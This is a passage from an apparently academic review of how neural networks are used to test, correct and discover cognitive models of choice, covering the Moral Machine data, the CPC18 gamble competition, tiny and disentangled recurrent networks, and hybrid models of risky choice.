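Without information about who was choosing, the networks predicted choices no better than the logistic model. With that information, they gained about two percentage points in both kinds of game. So some of what the logistic model treats as random exploration was predictable, mainly from individuals' habits. But the long games remained about six points harder to predict than the short ones, nearly the same gap as before. Luo and colleagues conclude that an inflexible model can't fully explain the extra variability.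 They also accept that this doesn't prove the rest is random, because gaze, fidgeting or boredom, which nobody recorded, might determine some choices.

A two-point gain in accuracy came with a surprisingly large gain in pseudo-R², probably because the negative log-likelihood heavily penalises confident mistakes. The logistic model was right about 77% of the time. If it had given the option it predicted a probability of 77% on every trial, its negative log-likelihood would have been about 0.54, the same as its actual score. Varying the probability from trial to trial therefore did not improve its score, which suggests that its predictions were often too confident. Estimating three parameters for each person and game length from about 50 games could easily cause this. Pulling each person's estimates towards the group average might have closed some of the gap without adding any new psychological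 assumptions to the model.

### Correcting a theory against the network

Kuperwajs and colleagues compared a theory with a network's predictions, following a general method from *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019). The term "regret" comes from machine learning. The idea is that a theory should be judged only on its errors in cases that someone could have predicted.

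Suppose the true mapping is f, the theory is g, and the observed responses are y, which equal f plus random noise with variance σ². Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to find the cases where f and g differ most, but noise affects every observed difference. In a dataset with many different cases, some will have very large noise just by chance, and these will crowd the top of any list of the theory's worst errors. Putting a network's prediction n in place of the responses gives

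average of (n − g)² = average of (f − g)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(n − f) + average of (n − f)²

The swap removes the noise but adds the network's own errors, n − f. It helps if the last two terms together are smaller than σ². The network's errors shrink as it gets more training data, while σ² stays the same. Since f is unknown, Agrawal and colleagues used the rule of thumb of trusting the network once it predicted better than the theory did.

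They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. They used 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty from a side if saving it meant swerving, and another if its members were crossing illegally. The 20 values and two penalties were the theory's only parameters. It predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions, and a network with over 3,000 parameters predicted 76.8%.

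The two ways of ranking errors put very different dilemmas at the top (the figures are the share choosing to kill the human side):

| Dilemma | People | Theory | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap from the data: four humans or four animals | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Largest gap from the network: a human crossing illegally or an animal crossing legally | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

According to the data, nearly all of the 649 people who saw the first dilemma chose to kill a man, a woman, a girl and an executive to save a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in those only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans, so they dismissed the result as noise. Ordinary sampling noise would move a figure based on 649 people by only a few points, so something probably went wrong when the website presented or recorded that dilemma. A researcher working from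 the raw errors would have started by trying to explain the result.

The second dilemma revealed a fault in the theory. The car would hit the human unless it swerved, and most people chose to save the human. The theory predicted the opposite because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals whatever the other circumstances, and a similar rule that favours the young over the old. They then refitted the theory and ranked the gaps again. After four rounds, the theory matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%.

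In each round, a researcher had to see what the top cases had in common and put it into words. The later additions were more complicated, with combinations of two and three conditions, so the final theory takes longer to read than the first, even though every term has a meaning.

Searching a large dataset can turn up chance patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues ran three new experiments with new participants and predictions registered in advance. The revised theory had needed an exception for criminals, who did not get the usual preference for humans over animals. In the new data, people saved criminals over dogs 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other humans. People also held illegal crossing against a child and an adult together more than against a child alone, and three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. The third experiment confirmed a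 subtler effect on how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal.

Later researchers have also used large language models as the reference, as in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. But Oh and Gobet (2026) warn in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the noise ceilings such models give are untested outside the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

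### Where behavioural theory improves the prediction

The best evidence that theory can help prediction comes from choices between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition, CPC18. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems, each with two options whose payoffs and, usually, probabilities were stated. In most rounds people also saw how their earlier choices had turned out. Entrants had to predict the proportion of people choosing each option in 60 further problems, whose results the organisers withheld until the deadline.

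The organisers published a behavioural model called BEAST as a starting point. BEAST assumes that people respond mainly to average payoffs and to how likely they are to regret a choice, and it gives four other tendencies smaller roles. Unlike prospect theory, it does not assume that people believe the stated probabilities.

To make the scores easier to interpret, Plonsky and colleagues converted them into an "equivalent number of observations". A score of 10 means that the model predicts the next person's choices about as well as the average of 10 other people's choices would. Out of 20 submissions:

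| Submission | Rank | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with features from BEAST | 1 | 23.7 |
| Purely behavioural model, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only one that used no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two entries was well within what chance could produce, while the theory-free entry was significantly worse than the winner. One entry is weak evidence about what machine learning could do without theory, but the organisers had also looked for a good baseline that did not use a behavioural model's predictions and had not found one.

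The winner used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included 13 features that describe tendencies BEAST assumes, and BEAST's own prediction for each problem. After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues retrained it without the 13 features, and then without BEAST's predictions, and it did worse both times. They also found a correlation of 0.963 between the winner's predictions and BEAST's. A reader can't follow 38 inputs through all those trees, but for most problems can explain the winner's prediction by explaining BEAST's.

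Theory can help machine learning predict choices when data are scarce, as with the competition's 210 problems, and also when they are plentiful. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes networks trained first on artificial choices generated from existing theory and then on a much smaller set of real ones. They predicted the competition data much better than earlier models had, without hand-made features. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the journal version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning approach on two large datasets, where it still beat neural networks trained on extensive data. The winner is not itself a readable theory, so this result doesn't show that cognitive models predict as well as the best predictor. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable,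 and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) comes closer to showing that. It presents a version of BEAST that remains interpretable and predicts about as well as deep networks on the largest public dataset of such choices.

### Why the gap changes with the data and the baseline

A cognitive model needs little data to find its best parameter values, and more data hardly helps after that. A network predicts poorly with little data but keeps improving as it gets more. Suppose a cognitive model scores 1.00 per trial however much data it has, where lower is better. A network scores 1.10 with 10,000 trials, and each doubling of the data halves the gap between its score and the 0.90 it would reach with unlimited data. The network matches the cognitive model with 20,000 trials and clearly beats it with 80,000, when it scores 0.925. Three research groups studying the same behaviour with these different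 amounts of data could therefore reach three different conclusions about which kind of model is better.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a network on subsets of the Moral Machine data. It did worse than the simple theories on small subsets and better on large ones. Networks also did worse than a logistic model when Luo and colleagues used only the first game each person played. The networks averaged 82.8% accuracy in short games and 75.3% in long ones, compared with 88.1% and 76.7% for the logistic model. The test set had only about 140 games, so chance may explain some of the difference. According to *Machine learning for modeling human decisions*, a shortage of data is an important bottleneck for the whole approach.

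The choice of cognitive model can matter even more. Plonsky and colleagues compared several theories on choices people made before seeing any outcomes, the situation prospect theory was built for. BEAST scored 15.2 equivalent observations, and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. A network that scored 12 on those problems would easily beat prospect theory but lose to BEAST. A researcher who had tested only prospect theory against the network might conclude that behavioural theory had missed a great deal.

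Researchers may leave out the strongest theory for practical reasons. *Beyond analytic bounds* criticises a comparison of risky-choice models that excluded every model without an easily fitted likelihood function, including those that need simulations to make predictions. That ruled out BEAST. There is no reason to expect the right theory of human choice to be easy to fit.

### What a gap cannot settle

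A better score for the network shows that the cognitive model missed something predictable, but doesn't identify what. Even a ranked list of the worst cases may not reveal it, as the failure of the phantom features showed. It may also be impractical to find a readable replacement. *Machine learning for modeling human decisions* argues from computational learning theory that turning an accurate predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one is sometimes computationally intractable.

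The missing structure may also be specific to the experiment. Held-out data usually come from the same website and the same kind of participants as the training data, so a network scores better if it predicts their peculiarities. An opening move in the upper left corner may reflect planning, or just where people tend to tap on a phone. Critics have similarly argued that the risky-choice networks in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) partly learned how noisily one group of online participants answered.

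A new experiment can reveal a fault in a dataset that more held-out data from the same source would not. The criminals-and-dogs effect appeared again with different people on a different website, so it is unlikely to come from a fault in the Moral Machine's records. It could still depend on the format, since the new participants also chose whom a car should hit.

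## Shrinking the network until its states can be read

A researcher who has only a ranked list of a cognitive model's worst errors must guess what causes them. Much of that guessing might be unnecessary if the network itself were readable. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted recurrent networks, often with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people, and then worked out what those units were doing.

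They took their data from earlier studies of six tasks:

| Task | What the subject has to track | Subjects | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | Which of two options is better; the two swap without warning | 2 monkeys, 10 mice | 15,500 and 67,009 in total |
| Two-stage | Which of two places gives more rewards; each option usually leads to one of them | 4 rats, 10 mice | 33,957 and 133,974 in total |
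| Transition-reversal two-stage | The same, and also which option leads where | 17 mice | 230,237 in total |
| Three-option reversal | Which of three options is best | 1,010 people | 160 each |
| Four-option drifting bandit | Four payoffs that drift | 918 people | 150 each |
| Original two-stage | Where each option leads, and the best of two further options there | 1,961 people | 200 each |

Researchers use two-stage tasks to distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a rat chooses option A, which leads to place 1 on 80% of trials. This time the rat ends up in place 2 and gets a reward. A model-free learner, such as a Q-learning agent, credits option A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner credits place 2 and becomes more likely to choose option B, which usually leads there.

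For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 classical models. Besides these two kinds of learner, the set included models that estimate the probability that option A is currently better and update it by Bayes' rule. Many variants added forgetting or a habit of repeating choices.

They scored the models by nested cross-validation. For each animal, they cut the trials into blocks of about 150 and divided the blocks into ten groups. They held out one group for the final score, fitted each model on eight of the others, and used the remaining group to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They repeated this until every group had been held out for scoring. Unlike Dezfouli and colleagues, they therefore never chose a model's settings on the data they used to score it.

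In every animal dataset, the best network beat every classical model. Performance stopped improving at two units for the monkeys' reversal task and the rats' two-stage task, and at four for the transition-reversal task. At each size, a network also beat every classical model with the same number of state variables, although Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

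### A small state with many parameters

These networks have very little memory, but with one or two units they still have 40 to 80 parameters, while the cognitive models have 2 to 10.

Ji-An and colleagues used a "switching" version of the GRU for the one-unit networks in the animal tasks, because the ordinary version predicted less well at that size. The switching version has a separate set of nine weights and biases for each thing that can happen on a trial. The reversal task has four possibilities (either option, with or without a reward), so the network has 36 parameters before the output weights. In the two-stage task, the place the animal reaches also matters, which makes eight possibilities and 72 parameters.

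A one-unit network carries a single number from one trial to the next, and in a task with two options that number determines the choice probabilities. A researcher can therefore describe the network completely with one curve for each possible outcome, showing how the number changes from any starting value. In the reversal task, the 36 parameters only determine the shapes of four curves, so a reader can read the curves instead of the parameters.

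Unlike the equations of Q-learning, though, these curves can take many shapes, so the reader learns how the network behaves only after the fitting.

### Reading a one-unit network

Ji-An and colleagues measure a model's current preference by its log odds, or logit:

L = ln(p(A) / p(B))

L is zero when the model is indifferent and positive when it prefers A. For each outcome, they plot the change in L from one trial to the next against the current L. They call this plot a phase portrait, a term from dynamical systems. Where an outcome's curve crosses zero, that outcome leaves the preference unchanged. If the crossing is stable, the preference settles there when the same outcome keeps occurring.

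The portrait of Q-learning is easy to work out in a version with one state variable, in which the value of B is always minus the value of A. With a reward counted as 1 and no reward as 0, the update becomes

change in L = α(L* − L)

where L* is 2β after a rewarded choice of A, −2β after a rewarded choice of B, and 0 after any choice without a reward. Each outcome gives a straight line with slope −α. The lines for the two unrewarded outcomes coincide.

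A reward changes the preference more when it is more surprising. For example, if α is 0.3 and β is 2, L* is 4 for rewarded choices of A. When L is 0, the model has a 50% chance of choosing A, and a reward from A raises L by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. When L is −2, the model has only a 12% chance of choosing A, and the same reward raises L by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

A Bayesian model has a different portrait. In the monkeys' task, the better option paid off 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. When A is chosen, getting no reward is therefore 7/3 times as likely if B is the better option than if A is. The same ratio holds for getting a reward when B is chosen. The model responds identically to these two outcomes, so its four curves merge into two, and neither leads to indifference. A surprising reward also has little effect on a strong belief. Ignoring the chance that the options have just swapped, a reward from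 A raises the model's probability that A is the better option from 50% to 70%, but from 5% to only 11%.

When Ji-An and colleagues fitted a one-unit network to one monkey's choices, its phase portrait looked more like Q-learning's. Unrewarded trials moved the preference towards indifference, and surprising rewards shifted it a lot. The researchers point out that an ordinary comparison of model scores could have led to the same conclusion.

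The portrait also had features that neither model shares. Its curves were bent, so the learning rate depended on the current preference. Rearranging the Q-learning formula gives the learning rate as the change in L divided by the remaining distance, L* − L. This ratio is constant along a straight line. On a bent curve with L* at 4, a reward might raise L by 1.2 when L starts at 0 and by 3 when it starts at −2, giving learning rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Q-learning with a fixed α cannot reproduce this variation.

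When the monkey strongly preferred one option, the effect of an unrewarded trial depended on which option it had just chosen, a sign of a habit of repeating choices that appears only when preferences are strong. Repeated rewards also produced a stronger preference for one option than for the other. Ji-An and colleagues checked such features with targeted tests. They also trained a separate network to distinguish choices simulated by their fitted networks from those simulated by classical models, then applied it to the animals' real choices.

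### Indifference after a reward

In the two-stage task, a rat sometimes chose A, landed in place 2 (the less likely result) and received a reward. A model-free learner would then shift its preference towards A, while a model-based learner would shift towards B. In the fitted networks, the fixed point for this outcome was close to zero, so the reward moved the rat towards having no preference. Ji-An and colleagues call this reward-induced indifference. They found it in several rats and mice, and report that none of their cognitive models showed it. Animals that showed the effect more strongly also tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.62).

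However, one of those models can produce something very similar. It adds a model-free value, weighted 1 − w, to a model-based value, weighted w. If a rat kept choosing A, landing in place 2 and getting a reward, the model-free value of A would approach 1. The model-based value would approach 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, because A usually leads to the other place. At w = 0.625 the two weighted values cancel, and the model becomes indifferent. A two-unit network predicted the rats' choices better than this mixture, so the mixture is not the whole explanation. But two opposing strategies in rough balance could still produce a fixed point near zero, and a one-unit network could not show them separately.

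### From a picture back to an equation

With two units, the state is a point on a plane, and arrows can show where each outcome moves it. Ji-An and colleagues fitted such a network to one monkey in the reversal task, with each unit supplying the score of one option. In Q-learning, every arrow is parallel to an axis, because only the value of the chosen option changes. In the network, the arrows for unrewarded trials pointed towards the diagonal, where the two values are equal.

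This suggests a rule for what happens to option a when it gives no reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α₀(Q(other) − Q(a))

After a choice with no reward, the value of the chosen option drifts towards the value of the other one. This resembles ordinary learning if the monkey chose the option it prefers, but has the opposite effect if it chose the worse one. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.3, the other has a value of 0.5, and α₀ is 0.2. The chosen option's value rises to 0.34, whereas Q-learning with the same learning rate would lower it to 0.24.

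Ji-An and colleagues built a cognitive model around this rule, with four parameters that each have a stated role. It predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network, which has at least ten times as many parameters. For this monkey, nearly all of the network's advantage could be written in a few readable lines. Kuperwajs and colleagues, working with a much larger network and a much harder task, recovered only about a tenth of their network's advantage by searching a list of errors.

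### Plotting the preferences of a larger network

A researcher can draw the same plot for any network that chooses between two options, since the plot requires only the choice probabilities. Ji-An and colleagues trained an LSTM with 48 units to earn rewards in a two-stage task, without using animal data. It earned 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.68 for an agent that always made the right choice and 0.5 for guessing.

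The phase portrait of the trained LSTM resembled that of a Bayesian model with one state variable and clearly differed from that of a model-based learner. It also differed from the portraits of animals doing the same task. Earlier researchers had concluded that networks trained this way use model-based learning, based on how often the networks repeated a choice after each kind of outcome and on internal signals that resembled prediction errors. But other strategies can produce the same patterns.

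The match was not perfect. Each combination of preference and outcome leads to one change in the Bayesian model, but in the LSTM the same combination could lead to several slightly different changes, which appeared on the plot as bundles of parallel lines. Ji-An and colleagues traced these differences to earlier outcomes, so the network retained some information about the past that the Bayesian model discards. A score for overall agreement could easily have hidden this.

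### How much data the method needs

Ji-An and colleagues checked their fitting method with a recovery test, in which they simulated choices from Q-learners and Bayesian learners and fitted small networks to them. The networks predicted the choices about as well as the models that generated them, and the best network had the same number of state variables as the true model. The extra parameters had therefore not led the networks to fit noise.

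With real animals, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the cognitive models. Mice and monkeys typically complete that many, but most people in such experiments complete only a few hundred.

Ji-An and colleagues got round this problem with knowledge distillation. They first trained a larger network, the teacher, on all the subjects together, with each subject's identity as an extra input. They then trained a tiny network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. These probabilities are more informative than the choices themselves. If a mouse has a 70% chance of going left, a single choice shows only left or right, while a good teacher outputs a probability close to 0.7.

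Ji-An and colleagues varied the amount of data for one representative mouse in the transition-reversal task. A student network beat the best model-free learner of the same size with 350 trials, while a network trained on that mouse alone needed 3,000 to do so. The comparison favours the student somewhat, because its teacher was also trained on data from the other 16 mice. Cognitive models can use group data too, but they fitted theirs to each subject separately.

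### Charging the network for information

In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), Miller, Eckstein and colleagues kept the state small another way. They gave each network five state variables and penalized it for using them, so the fitting determined how many remained in use.

Their design also keeps the variables apart. Instead of sharing one grid of weights, each state variable z has its own small network, which computes a weight w and a target u on every trial:

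z ← (1 − w)z + wu

This is the Q-learning update with w as the learning rate and u in place of the reward, except that w and u can depend on the last choice, the last reward and the other state variables.

Each of those inputs has to pass through a noisy channel called an information bottleneck, and so does each state variable on its way to the next trial. A channel multiplies its input z by a number m and adds random noise with variance σ. Fitting sets both numbers. When m is 0 and σ is 1, the output is pure noise and reveals nothing about the input, so the channel is closed. Any other setting carries a cost, which measures how far the output's distribution is from that pure noise:

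cost = ½(m²z² + σ − 1 − ln σ)

A closed channel has a penalty of zero. A nearly clean one, with m = 1 and σ = 0.01, has a penalty of about 2.3 on a trial when z is 1. The fitting minimises the negative log-likelihood plus λ times the sum of the channels' penalties, where λ is a weight chosen by the researcher. At λ = 0.01, the nearly clean channel adds 0.023 per trial, so it is worth keeping open only if it improves the log-likelihood by at least that much. At λ = 0.001, the required improvement is only 0.0023. The fitting can also settle on a noisier channel, which has a smaller penalty but passes on less information.

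Miller and colleagues first tested the design on artificial agents in a two-option drifting bandit. When fitted to a Q-learner, the network closed three of its five state variables and left two open. Each open variable closely followed the agent's value for one option and changed only when the agent chose that option.

They then tried an actor-critic agent, which also has two state variables but uses them differently. One is a running average of recent rewards, whichever option they came from. The other is the preference between the options, and its update depends on whether the latest reward was above or below that average. The fitted network recovered this structure. One variable received information only about rewards, while the other received the choice, the reward and the first variable. An ordinary network could have predicted the choices just as well without separating the two quantities.

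For each agent, Miller and colleagues used 1,000 sessions of 500 trials, or half a million choices. Success with that much data doesn't show that the method would find the right structure in a typical human dataset, and they expect it to work only with fairly large datasets.

### What the penalty found in rats

Miller and colleagues next fitted their networks to 20 rats doing the same bandit task. Researchers had built the best existing model by hand after a long analysis of these data. It combines a fast component that seeks rewards, a slower one that repeats past choices, and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The new networks predicted about as well as this model at λ = 0.003 and narrowly better at λ = 0.001, where they also matched an LSTM.

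For one rat, they show how the fitted network changed with the penalty:

| Penalty λ | State variables in use | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes seeking rewards with repeating choices |
| 0.01 | 2 | Adds a slower variable that only repeats choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | Adds a very slow variable that alters how the other two update |

The three-variable network resembles the hand-built model, which is encouraging because nobody gave it those components. But in the hand-built model the very slow component influences choices directly, whereas in the network it changes the update rules of the other two. Miller and colleagues don't claim to know which version is right, and regard the method as a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments must test. One option is to set a state variable to zero on certain trials and compare the behaviour the network then predicts with a rat's behaviour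 when experimenters silence part of its brain.

The networks beat the hand-built model only at the lowest penalty, but the examples Miller and colleagues present as readable come from higher penalties. The number of variables in use depends on λ as well as on the rat. A researcher might conclude from the first row of the table alone that this rat has a single tendency, and from the third that it has three that interact. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at each of several penalties and inspecting them all.

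They also suggest comparing their networks, on the same datasets, with tiny networks and with hybrid models, which replace only part of a cognitive model. Ji-An and colleagues later said the disentangled design might suit behaviour too complex for their own design.

### Whether this works only because the tasks are simple

The animal tasks have only two options and one point at which to choose. Ji-An and colleagues agree that such behaviour should need few state variables. They estimate how many it needs, which they call its dimensionality, by adding units to the network until its predictions stop improving significantly. For most animals, this number was one or two in the reversal and two-stage tasks, and between one and four in the transition-reversal task.

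These estimates can be too low if there is too little data or if a variable changes very slowly. For example, cutting the data into blocks of about 150 trials might hide a very slow tendency like the one Miller and colleagues found in rats. The estimates can also be too high, because a network may need extra units to reproduce a complicated rule that has only one variable.

The three human tasks are a harder test. Student networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best on them, and networks with 50 units did about as well. Ji-An and colleagues answer the concern about simplicity by noting that even networks with two to four units outperformed every cognitive model with the same number of state variables.

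Nobody can read a portrait with 20 dimensions by eye, so for these tasks they approximated each network by a linear formula. In the four-option bandit, where Pᵢ is the preference for option i and r is the reward, it is

change in Pᵢ ≈ b₀ + b_R r + b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + b₃P₃ + b₄P₄

For Q-learning, b_R is αβ for the chosen option and zero for the others. In the networks fitted to people, a reward sometimes lowered the preferences for unchosen options. On the next trial, this has the same effect as a larger rise for the chosen option, because the softmax rule depends only on differences between scores. The two differ only in how the preferences change later. Adding the drop for unchosen options to a cognitive model improved its predictions.

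For this analysis, Ji-An and colleagues used networks with four units in the four-option bandit and three units in the other two human tasks, fewer than in the networks that predicted people best. The formula therefore leaves out whatever the larger networks gained from their additional units. It also leaves out any bends in the curves, like those that revealed the monkey's changing learning rate. The hardest of these tasks has only six possible actions, and Miller and colleagues expect that much more complex tasks might require impractically large datasets for their method.

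## Replacing one part of a cognitive model at a time

Ji-An and colleagues started with a network and made it smaller until a person could read it. Researchers can also start with a cognitive model and make it more flexible by replacing one of its equations with a small network. In this hybrid model, the network receives the same inputs as the equation and produces the same kind of output, so the rest of the model works as before.

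In Q-learning, for example, a network could replace the update rule. From the same inputs, the old estimate and the reward, it could learn almost any rule for the new estimate, such as one in which disappointments count twice as much as pleasant surprises, or one in which all rewards above 80 points count the same.

The researcher fits both versions and compares them on held-out data. If the hybrid predicts better, the equation that the network replaced was wrong or too simple. A ranked list of errors does not identify the faulty equation. If the hybrid predicts no better, other rules with the same inputs probably wouldn't help much either, including rules nobody has thought of. This second conclusion depends on the network having had enough data to find a better rule if one existed.

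### Free curves in theories of risky choice

Peterson and colleagues used this design to study choices between two gambles. Their data come from choices13k, an online dataset of over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems, introduced in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. The main analysis uses 9,831 problems, and a model has to predict the proportion of people who choose gamble A in each one.

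They put the theories in order from most to least constrained. In the formulas below, x stands for a payoff, p for its probability, and the sums run over the possible outcomes of gamble A:

| Theory | Value of gamble A | What the networks learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Σ u(x)p | The curve u, which gives the subjective value of money |
| Prospect theory | Σ u(x)π(p) | u, and the curve π, which gives the subjective weight of a probability |
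| Value-based | f(all of A's payoffs and probabilities) | Any way of valuing one gamble |
| Context-dependent | No separate value | Any function of both gambles together |

The first three theories turn the two gambles' values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule. In expected utility and prospect theory, a 10% chance of $50 adds the same amount to a gamble's value whatever else the gamble contains. The value-based theory drops that restriction, but one gamble's value still can't depend on what the other offers.

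Even the value-based theory rules out many patterns of choice. Under the softmax rule, the log odds of choosing A over B are proportional to the difference between their values. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the log odds are 1. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, the log odds of A over C must be 2, so every value-based theory predicts that people choose A over C 88% of the time.

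Peterson and colleagues trained each model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others. The expected-utility model favoured the more popular gamble in 81.41% of problems, the prospect-theory model in 82.33%, and the context-dependent network in 84.81%. In squared error, the value-based model improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting each gamble affect how people see the other brought the largest gain.

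The learned curves closely resemble the ones theorists had proposed. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, the curve differs for gains and losses, and people give low to medium probabilities too much weight, although by much less than most studies of prospect theory suggest. The learned curves still predicted better than any that theorists had proposed, and needed only a quarter of the data (for u) or a fifth (for π) to do so. The larger errors in the theorists' models came from assuming that people value each gamble separately.

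Cumulative prospect theory, the modern version of prospect theory, predicted better than the original on datasets the size of earlier ones, but slightly worse on the full dataset.

The context-dependent network doesn't show what kind of context matters, so Peterson and colleagues went back to the prospect-theory formula and let its utility function u and probability weighting function π vary with the problem. Letting u depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble helped only a little, but letting it depend on the payoffs in both gambles helped a lot. Letting π depend on the probabilities in both gambles added little more.

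A more compact model, the "mixture of theories", has two utility curves and two probability curves. Small networks take both gambles as input and set how much of each curve to use. One utility curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve leaves probabilities unchanged, and the other inflates small ones. The model predicted the more popular gamble in 84.15% of problems, close to the free network's accuracy, and it needed less data.

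A reader can understand all four curves. The networks that blend them are harder to understand, but Peterson and colleagues found that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve the model used.

### The same design with different participants

The mixture of theories has a separate rule for choices in which one gamble is plainly better. Suppose gamble A pays $20 or $10 with equal probability, and gamble B pays $15 or $10 with equal probability. A dominates B because it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more. For such choices, the model does not use any of its curves and instead applies one fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble.

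Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, questioned whether models trained on choices13k describe people in general. They compared choices13k with CPC15, a laboratory dataset in which 446 people at two Israeli universities chose between gambles in 150 problems. According to Plonsky and colleagues, each person faced 30 of these problems and made 25 choices in each. Because 150 problems are too few to train a network from scratch, Thomas and colleagues first trained one on artificial choices from BEAST, the behavioural model described earlier, and then on the laboratory data.

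They tested each network on held-out problems from both datasets. The figures are mean squared errors multiplied by 100:

| Network | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

An error of 0.53 means missing the proportion of people choosing a gamble by about 7 percentage points, and an error of 2.77 means missing it by about 17. Each network did much better on the kind of data it was trained on. Peterson and colleagues' network design, trained on the online data, had errors of 2.01 and 1.33. Simpler machine-learning models also predicted best on the kind of data they were trained on, so the problem came from differences in how the two groups of participants behaved rather than from one particular network.

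The difference was greatest when one gamble was much better than the other. In 95% of the laboratory results for problems with a dominating gamble, between 84% and 100% of choices went to that gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were answering more noisily, and they added noise to the laboratory network's predictions to test this:

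online prediction = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × σ(f × log odds of the laboratory prediction)

Here g is the share of people who guess, f shrinks everyone else's preferences towards indifference, and σ converts log odds back into a probability. Fitting g and f to the online data gave 0.276 and 0.624. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose gamble A, the log odds are 2.94. Multiplying them by f gives 1.84, which is a probability of 86%. Including the guessers lowers the final prediction to 76%.

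This reduced the laboratory network's error on the held-out online problems from 2.77 to 1.53, not far above the 1.30 of the network trained on online choices. Noise therefore accounts for most, though not necessarily all, of the difference between the two networks. The formula caps the share choosing a gamble at 86%, but some online results were higher. A few of those could be due to chance, because not many people answered each problem.

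Thomas and colleagues used SHAP, a popular automatic method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, but found no straightforward way to interpret the scores. Measures from psychology and economics worked better. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in the difference between the two networks' predictions. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%, and adding psychological measures raised it to 58%.

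Guessing also affects how to interpret the gain from context in Peterson and colleagues' results. Suppose 27.6% of people guess and everyone else follows a value-based theory, choosing A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time. Across the whole group, each of these rates is then 83%. A value-based model that fits both would have to predict 96% for A over C, but the guessers lower the actual rate to 86%. A free network can learn the 86%, so it would predict better even though nobody's valuation of one gamble depended on the other.

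Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but similarly noisy participants would produce the same pattern. Researchers could estimate how much of the gain depends on guessing by adding a guessing rate to every model in the sequence. The effect of payoffs in the other gamble might well remain, since guessing alone doesn't obviously explain why payoffs mattered so much more than probabilities.

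### Freeing the parts of a learning model

Each gambling problem includes everything a person needs to know, so these models have no memory. In a bandit task, a model also has to specify what people remember from earlier trials, and researchers can replace that part with a neural network too.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive and Interpretable*, first tried this on the 965-person dataset that Fintz and colleagues had used. They replaced the Q-learning update with a network that received the same two inputs, the old estimate and the reward. Prediction improved slightly, but the learned rule looked odd because it left low estimates unchanged, however large the reward.

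They pointed out that this could result from pooling data from different people. Participants who aren't paying attention earn little and don't respond to rewards, so much of the data about low estimates may come from them. A single rule fitted to everyone would then show no learning when estimates are low, even if no individual learned that way.

Surprisingly, a network that received only past choices predicted better than one that received only past rewards, without information about which option each reward came from. However, the most flexible models were still improving at the largest training set Eckstein and colleagues used, 825 people, and some results depended on which participants were in it.

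The later study by Eckstein and colleagues, the 862-person one described at the start, had more than four times as many trials. It compared five models:

| Model | What determines the chosen option's new estimate | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best hand-written model | Its old estimate and the reward, in a linear equation | 60.6% |
| Free update | Its old estimate and the reward, by any rule | 60.8% |
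| Context | The reward and the estimates of all four options | 65.4% |
| Separate memory | The reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Free network | No separate estimates; all choices and rewards feed one memory | 68.3% |

Every model except the free network also has a second part that uses past choices but not rewards. In the hand-written model, this part adds or subtracts a fixed amount for the last option chosen. In the three hybrids, it is a network, and it gains context and memory at the same steps as the reward part.

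### How the percentages come from the loss

As explained earlier, these accuracy figures are geometric-mean probabilities, not hit rates. If L is the total negative log-likelihood over n trials, then

accuracy = exp(−L/n)

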